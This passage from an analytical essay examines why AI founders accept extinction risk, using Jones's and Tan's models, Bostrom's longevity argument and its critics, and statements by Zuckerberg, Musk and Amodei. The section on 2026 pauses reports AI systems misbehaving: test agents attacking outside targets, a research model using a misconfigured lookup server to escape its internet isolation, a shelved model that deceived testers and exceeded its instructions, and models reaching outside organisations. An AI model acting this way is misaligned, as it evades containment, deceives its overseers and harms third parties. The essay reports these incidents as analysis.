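| Unlimited consumption, life expectancy doubled | 30% | 25% |

The rich person would accept nearly all of this risk for the sake of living longer. If he would accept a 10% chance of extinction even though he expected no extra years from AGI, then on these assumptions extra consumption can't be his reason. He might want status or power, hope to help other people, or believe somebody else will create the danger anyway. Jones's model includes only consumption and survival, so it can't distinguish between these motives. The contrast between rich and poor would be much weaker with a logarithmic curve.

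Jones's calculation therefore supports the earlier argument that getting rich should make a founder less willing to risk his life for more money. If he becomes more willing to risk extinction after getting rich, the wealth alone is probably not the reason.

### A rival who might build it anyway

A founder might also build AGI because he expects someone else to. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers who could each deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both developers suffer a loss of D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the average payoffs are

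Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the prize is $1 trillion, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $10 trillion. The leader loses $1.3 trillion on average and the follower loses $2 trillion. Leading is $700 billion better, although both developers would prefer that nobody deployed. If a catastrophe cost twice as much, the leader would lose $3.3 trillion and the follower $4 trillion, and the gap would still be $700 billion.

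In this example, a developer does better by leading than by following whenever the prize exceeds $125 billion, but expects to profit from leading only above about $2.6 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region" because competition leads developers to deploy even though they expect a net loss. The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The developers in the model do not feel second place as a psychological loss, so a founder in such a race could look desperate even when reasoning calmly.

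The result depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that if one developer holds back, the other deploys. If both held back, neither would lose anything. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way. He contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the stage before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can last if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. A founder who says the race can't be stopped is therefore stating a belief about his rivals, and his own decision to join may help make it true.

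Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. That may fit military power or market share, but it fits medicine less well. If a rival's AI cures ageing, the runner-up might be able to buy the treatment. The pressure to deploy first weakens if developers share the prize, and disappears if they split it equally. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the gains and financial penalties for unsafe deployment.

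A developer who thinks his own system would be safer than his rival's has another motive to race. Tan adds a "saviour premium" of D × (π for the developer − π for the rival) to the advantage of going first. In the example, a difference of 5 percentage points in π is worth $500 billion. The premium grows with D, so the developers who most fear a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race if they think their rivals are less careful.

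But a safer project reduces the risk only if the rival is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a founder believes that a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI if he doesn't, and that the rival's system would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Without his project, the risk is 60% of 25%, or 15%. If his project carries a 20% risk, going ahead raises the risk, even though his project is safer than the rival's. He reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of building AGI is above 20/25, or 80%.

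Even the 80% favours the founder, because it assumes that the rival gives up once the founder has succeeded. If the rival is still as likely to build an AGI afterwards, with the same 25% risk, the combined risk rises to 32%. The founder's project might also make the rival hurry. If two founders each put their own risk at 20% and the other's at 25%, at least one of them is wrong.

A founder can fail this test and still expect to live longer by going ahead. Using the same probabilities and Bostrom's lifespans, if the founder stays out, there is a 40% chance that nobody builds AGI and he gets 40 years, and a 45% chance that the rival succeeds and he gets 1,400. His average is 646 years. If he builds it himself, he has an 80% chance of 1,400 years, for an average of 1,120. Given these beliefs, his project lengthens his own expected life but does not make a catastrophe less likely. A founder who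 claims both benefits may be relying only on the argument about his own lifespan.

The two motives again favour different choices when the rival is safer. If a rival is certain to build AGI with a 15% risk, the founder gets an average of 1,190 years by letting the rival win and 1,120 by building it himself. A founder who cared only about survival and a cure for ageing should be content to finish second. One who still insists on winning may want the profits, distrust what the rival would do with the power, or simply feel second place as a loss.

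### Consent, descendants and other ways to live longer

Bostrom's paper drew strong objections, many of which concern who would bear the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström thinks that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom has replied to a similar complaint by returning to his comparison with surgery, where the patient makes the final decision but someone can still analyse the options to help him choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it gives a founder no right to act on it for everyone else, because a founder is at most the surgeon in this comparison and most of the patients haven't agreed to the operation.

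Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, but this is a guess that he doesn't support with a survey. Bostrom allows that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, because they may misjudge the risks or how good life after AGI would be. Häggström considers that kind of reasoning paternalistic when there is a large chance that everyone dies.

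Descendants are a more serious problem for the calculation. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he argues that younger people also care about parents who wouldn't survive the delay, so the two effects may roughly cancel. This argument covers only people already alive. Häggström also cares about later generations, all of whom extinction would prevent from existing.

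Even a modest concern for those generations delays the best launch date a great deal. Suppose the risk of extinction from a launch is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. The timing formula gives a wait of about 9 years, when the risk would be 32%, and an average of 774 more years of life. One online critic asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of the future. With these numbers, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

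Jones's results complicate the objection. When he gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only unlimited consumption, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also doubles life expectancy, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% figure holds only if nothing except AI would ever bring the same improvement. If people could get it a century later by safer means, having it sooner would not justify a 91% chance of losing the whole future.

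The critic who proposed giving up a tenth of life expectancy also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the catastrophe risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. Judged by life expectancy alone, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. For anyone who cares about the future, the first is even worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second plan would produce extremely unequal outcomes. His reply concedes the main point, that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough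 to make a gamble permissible.

Some critics object to leaving out future people. One argued that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete account of what matters, and that philosophers often work out what a single view implies before combining it with others. He has also written well-known papers on the value of future generations. Häggström is unpersuaded because he thinks Bostrom can fall back on this disclaimer whenever someone challenges the paper, while others use its conclusions to justify developing AGI quickly. When another reader raised the same worry, Bostrom agreed that people might well misuse the paper in this way.

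Other critics objected that the model makes death the worst possible outcome. AI could also leave many people alive in permanent servitude, or give long lives only to a few. Bostrom's formula assigns a positive value to every year of life, so it excludes servitude worse than death. If only a tenth of people received the life-extending treatments and the rest lived for 40 more years, the average person's acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. A founder who expected to be among the first patients would not have this reason to accept less risk.

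The most practical objection is that a founder who is sincerely worried about ageing could fund other research into longer life. Critics pointed out that Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance that such research will succeed without AGI. If it had a 30% chance of giving the founder the same 1,400 years, he would average 448 years without AGI instead of 40, and the acceptable catastrophe risk in the now-or-never choice would drop from 97% to 68%. At a 50% chance, it would drop to 49%.

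Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AGI, and his paper includes a version of the model in which death rates fall before AGI arrives. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then be sensible for them to delay AGI by 50 years, since most would still be alive to benefit. But he thinks progress has been slow so far and that new treatments could take a long time to reach most of the world. He also warns that civilisation might suffer some other disaster during a long wait.

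Slow progress is a weaker reason for a billionaire to gamble on AGI than it is for most people, because he can pay to speed that progress up. Some critics also mentioned cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough for revival, though very few people sign up. A founder who takes either possibility seriously has more to lose from a catastrophe than the 40 years in Bostrom's simple model, so he has a stronger reason to wait until AGI is safer.

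## What AI founders have said and done

Outsiders have to rely on essays, interviews, court cases and company decisions to learn why a founder accepts risk, because models can only show how much risk a founder could reasonably accept. Public statements are weak evidence, since a founder who talks about AI is usually also trying to hire people, raise money or influence lawmakers. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He also proposes AI legislation in the essay.

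Famous statements are a biased sample too. A founder may answer hundreds of questions about AI in a year, and journalists repeat the few answers that sound reckless or moving. Suppose half of all AI founders are driven mainly by a fear of death, and 60% of that half tell stories about illness in their families. If 40% of the other founders also tell such stories, because the stories help explain their work to the public, then hearing one from a founder should raise the probability that they are driven mainly by this fear from 50% to only 60%.

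It is easier to learn what a founder expects to happen without him than how he feels about it, because people state their predictions and others can check them. A founder's reference point might show if he called an outcome a loss even though it left him no worse off than he is today, or if he accepted odds that his own predictions didn't justify.

### A couple of hundred billion dollars

Mark Zuckerberg made his fortune from Facebook long before the current race to build AGI, so he is a good example of a founder who bets again after a big win. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, quotes his reasoning that if superintelligence is possible in three years and his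 company, Meta, has planned for five, it will be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology.

Being out of position sounds like a loss measured from a reference point, a place among the leaders, though a calm calculation could lead to the same remark. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in either three years or five. Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds fast and superintelligence takes five years, and it loses business worth more than that if it builds slowly and superintelligence takes three. The table shows how likely the three-year date must be before building fast is the better choice. The last two columns use the 1992 value function without adjusting the probabilities.

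| Cost of being late | No reference point | Counts a leading place as his already | Counts a leading place as a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 33% | 35% | 55% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 20% | 35% |
| $2 trillion | 9% | 12% | 23% |

A founder who already counts on leading decides almost as he would with no reference point, because the loss-aversion factor cancels out again, while one who sees leadership as a bonus is much more careful. Zuckerberg didn't say how likely he thought the early date was or how bad being late would be, so his remark could fit any of the columns. It does show that he believed Meta might miss out on the technology if it built slowly.

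*It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that, in the same interview, Zuckerberg accepted that the AI boom could end in a collapse, as earlier infrastructure booms had, and that Meta's survival did not depend on AI. Meta's security may explain more about his risk-taking than the famous remark does, because in March and Shapira's model a manager whose company is far from running out of money is freer to experiment. Zuckerberg was also comparing two commercial mistakes, so his remark can't show how he would weigh the danger of superintelligence killing people.

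By August 2026, Zuckerberg was making a different argument. In an essay that month, he wrote that most other labs were building AI for companies, governments and other institutions, and that power would shift from individuals to institutions if those labs led. This is a clearer counterfactual, because it predicts what rivals would do with their lead. But Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026) notes that Meta was under pressure to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Zuckerberg was also defending the company's spending on data centres. He may sincerely hold both his earlier and later views. Still, he changed his argument while keeping the same plan, which gives outsiders less reason to think the argument produced the plan.

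### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). If so, he was acting on a counterfactual belief that Google would dominate AI unless somebody else built it. His account is weaker evidence that he was judging outcomes against a reference point, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and he was not defending a profitable lead. He might still have felt Google's dominance as a loss of influence.

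Musk was recalling a decision made eleven years earlier, during a legal dispute over its consequences. He had sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others for $150 billion, accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the organisation's original mission. At the trial, lawyers examined internal communications, and OpenAI argued that Musk had once supported commercial structures. In May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whose account of OpenAI's purpose was right.

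Private messages from the time of a decision are usually better evidence of motive than interviews given years later, because their writers weren't addressing the public. But founders also write privately to persuade donors and partners, and each side in a lawsuit chooses messages that help its case.

In the July interview, Musk said his plan had backfired. Some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, which became a leader in AI, and he thinks the overall effect was to speed up the race. In one respect he got what he says he wanted, because Google doesn't have AI to itself. But a founder who joins the race to stop one company from winning can also bring AGI closer. Suppose Google alone had a 40% chance of building AGI by a certain date. If two more companies each had the same chance, independently, the chance that at least one of the three would succeed is 78%.

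Musk's regret may be sincere, but it also suited his plan to appeal against the verdict. His praise for a competitor is more revealing. He said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman, and he called Amodei a principled person who is really worried about the future of AI. If Musk's only aim were to keep AGI out of careless hands, he could give up his own project and help the rival he trusts. His decision to keep competing is at most a hint that he also cares about winning, because he may doubt that Anthropic will win or think that several labs are safer than one.

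### A cure that came a few years late

Amodei has written about illness as a reason to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he says that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he feels the urgency personally. In his November essay, he adds that he began his career as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases, including those in his own family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

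The story fits both explanations. A death just before a cure could give someone a reference point from which every later death from disease feels like a loss that people should have prevented. But the story also illustrates that people die when medical research is delayed, and someone who had never lost a relative could accept that fact and want AI just as soon.

Amodei traces his interest in curing disease to the start of his career, years before Anthropic existed. If he remembers correctly, success in business can't have created this motive, though it has given him far more power to act on it. That counts against one version of the hypothesis, in which founders turn to defeating death because they have already succeeded at everything else.

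Amodei is also writing about disease, a more modest target than ageing. Curing most major diseases might add a couple of decades to an average life, which is closer to Bostrom's 60-year case than to his 1,400-year one. A reference point can change the choice in the 60-year case, so Amodei's feelings about illness might affect his decisions more than they would if he expected to live for centuries.

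Yet he tells the story at the start of an argument for slowing down. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make their systems safer. That delay is not much shorter than the one that led to his father's death, and someone who could think only of escaping disease would be unlikely to propose it. A calm calculation might well support it, since with Bostrom's death rates and 1,400-year lifespan, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 16%.

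### Dice, rivals and a promise to stop

Amodei rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. Like the executives Shapira interviewed, he expects to influence the result. On Weber and Zuchel's evidence, a founder who doesn't see his choice as a bet may be more careful after a gain. But a founder who overestimates his control will also underestimate the danger.

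Others doubt that careful work by companies is enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe in careful work because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief may still be true, but such a motive is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't rely on Amodei's own account.

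Amodei believed that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He calls the process a "Race to the Top", in which recruits, customers and journalists reward good practices, so other companies copy them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

At least one former employee disagrees. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the rush to superintelligence was gambling with people's lives. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Tan's model predicts that a developer who fears a catastrophe and thinks its rivals are careless will race to be first, even if nobody there feels second place as a loss. Coxon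 resigned in protest and Amodei runs the company, so both have reasons to slant their accounts of it.

Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, though it still works to some extent for one that is behind, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he cares mainly about spreading good practices, losing the lead would be a setback he could live with, but he should find it much harder to accept if he feels second place as a loss. Whether Anthropic is willing to fall behind for safety would therefore test his account better than anything he writes.

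He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A person acting on a belief should be able to say what would change his mind, so this is some evidence for the sober explanation. But the promise is hard to check, because he doesn't say how high the risk would have to be.

Outsiders disagree about how large Amodei now thinks the risk is. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader said that Amodei had repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15–25%. Another guessed that he would put it below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first. Both could be right, because the first figure is for AI in general and the second is for AI under his own control, but these are very different gambles.

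The first commenter also suggested that things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. By the earlier test, Anthropic would then reduce the risk only if the competitor were more than 50% likely to build the technology if Anthropic didn't, even if the competitor gave up once Anthropic had won.

### The delays of 2026

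Actions that lose a company money or time are better evidence than words, and in the second half of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work. In the table, pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards it for doing tasks well.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
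|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | A security incident in July, and early signs that a coming model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October | The model was deceptive in tests and went beyond its instructions |
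| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment, and said that no incident was involved |

In the July incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the incident as one of two developments that showed the growing risk. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for similar developments outside the company. His remark is another belief about what others will do, and it isn't evidence that he feels their progress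 as a loss.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), the September pause also followed a scare in which a research model used a misconfigured address-lookup server to get past the barrier that kept it off the internet, and OpenAI stopped the work until it had investigated and improved its protection. By November, the company had concluded that isolating highly capable models was not enough to contain them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

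In March and Shapira's model, a near-disaster shifts managers' attention from their target to survival, which could explain such pauses. A simpler explanation is that almost any company would stop work on a system that had just broken out of its enclosure.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because the company gave up a planned product. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which makes publicity a less likely motive. But a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers might have complained or sued. The decision shows that OpenAI was unwilling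 to take that commercial risk, but it is weaker evidence about how Altman would weigh humanity's survival against finishing first.

Anthropic's delay comes closest to voluntary restraint. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which can be stolen) and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay proactive and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Still, the company had recently had scares of its own. In July it disclosed that several of its models had gained access to three outside organisations since April, the Washington Examiner reports. In September Amodei argued that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

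Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would lose people's trust for very little gain. The company has started giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could eventually let someone check. Mowshowitz says more generally that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are hard to see from outside.

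### What six weeks costs a founder

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a rival that kept working at full speed could halve it in that time. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work and continued its research. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

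In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop better ones. Lifland's group expects this to matter more than the six-week delay. The group estimates that keeping the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

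These delays are too short to test whether a founder is gambling to escape death. The 40-year-old founder from the timing example has a 0.2% chance of dying in the coming year, which is about 1 in 4,300 over six weeks and 1 in 60,000 over three days. Even a man who was terrified of ageing could accept such a delay in return for a slightly safer AGI. A ten-year delay would be a test, because he would have about a 3% chance of dying while he waited and would be ten years older when any cure arrived.

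The delays are a somewhat better test of the idea that founders can't bear to fall behind. Anthropic gave up some time against its rivals, which a founder who would do anything to stay ahead would not have done. But its main American rival had also been slowing down, so Anthropic gave up less than it otherwise would have.

The delays therefore count against an extreme version of the hypothesis, in which success has left founders unable to hold back whatever the danger. They are barely relevant to a moderate version, in which founders are somewhat bolder than they would be without their fortunes or rivals. To test that version, researchers would need to know how long the same people would have waited if they had been poorer or further ahead. Company decisions also involve safety staff, lawyers and boards, so a cautious or reckless decision doesn't prove that the founder shares that attitude.

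### Slowing together and slowing alone

Outsiders can learn more about a founder's motives from his response to a proposed slowdown if they know whether his rivals would slow down too. The table shows how three simplified founders should react.

| What he mainly wants | If every company slows down | If only his company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| To live long enough for a cure | He resists a long delay | He minds less, since he could use a rival's cure |
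| To avoid finishing second | He accepts, especially if he is ahead | He resists |
| To stop careless rivals from getting there first | He accepts | He resists, unless a careful rival is in the lead |

Altman and Amodei both joined calls in September 2026 for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators straight away, but he likewise wants government support for limits on the pace of progress across the industry. He still calls a complete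 pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

This pattern fits the second and third rows of the table better than the first. But the founders have discussed waits of only months, or a year or two, and someone hoping for a cure might also accept those. The second and third rows are also hard to tell apart, because a founder who hates losing and one who sincerely distrusts his rivals would both ask for rules that bind everyone. They would act differently only if a rival they considered safer took the lead.

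Amodei's change of mind about slowing down shows how hard it is to separate these motives. In his September essay, he says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now supports a slower pace because AI is speeding up its own development, the Hugging Face incident alarmed him, and current models are worth studying. These are all beliefs about the world that could change a sober person's mind.

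But Anthropic's position has changed as well. In 2023 it was a young company chasing OpenAI, and by 2026 it was among the leaders. A founder who judged success by whether he was in first place would also have opposed a pause while he was behind and favoured one once he was ahead. Amodei points out that a coordinated slowdown would let companies keep their commercial advantage. Zuckerberg fits the pattern too, since he was still arguing for more data centres in August while his company was trying to catch up. With so few founders to compare, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that any of them is insincere.

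The house-money effect fits Amodei's change of mind less well. His company became much more successful between 2023 and 2026, which should have made him bolder, yet he became more willing to slow down. He might have become even more cautious without that success, but nobody can observe that.

### Shares that founders can sell

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, which made it easier for its founders to sell their shares. Merkle and colleagues found that people take less risk once they have cashed in, which suggests that Anthropic's founders might now become more careful. Lotz notes that Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the listing.

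The delay can't support that prediction, because a founder who keeps his shares still has only a paper fortune, and insiders usually can't sell until some months after a listing. Anthropic had also planned to begin pretraining in November, so it may well have decided on the delay before the listing.

The theory doesn't give a clear prediction even for a founder who sells, because researchers don't know how much of a mental account a partial sale closes. After the listing, he also sees a new share price every trading day. If his reference point follows that price, a fall might tempt him to gamble to win back the loss, even though he is still far richer than he was a year earlier.

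A proper test would compare founders who have sold most of their shares with founders who have sold few, when they face similar decisions about safety. Insiders at American companies have to report their sales publicly, so researchers will be able to see who has sold. But they would have only a handful of founders to study, and those who sell early may already have been more cautious.
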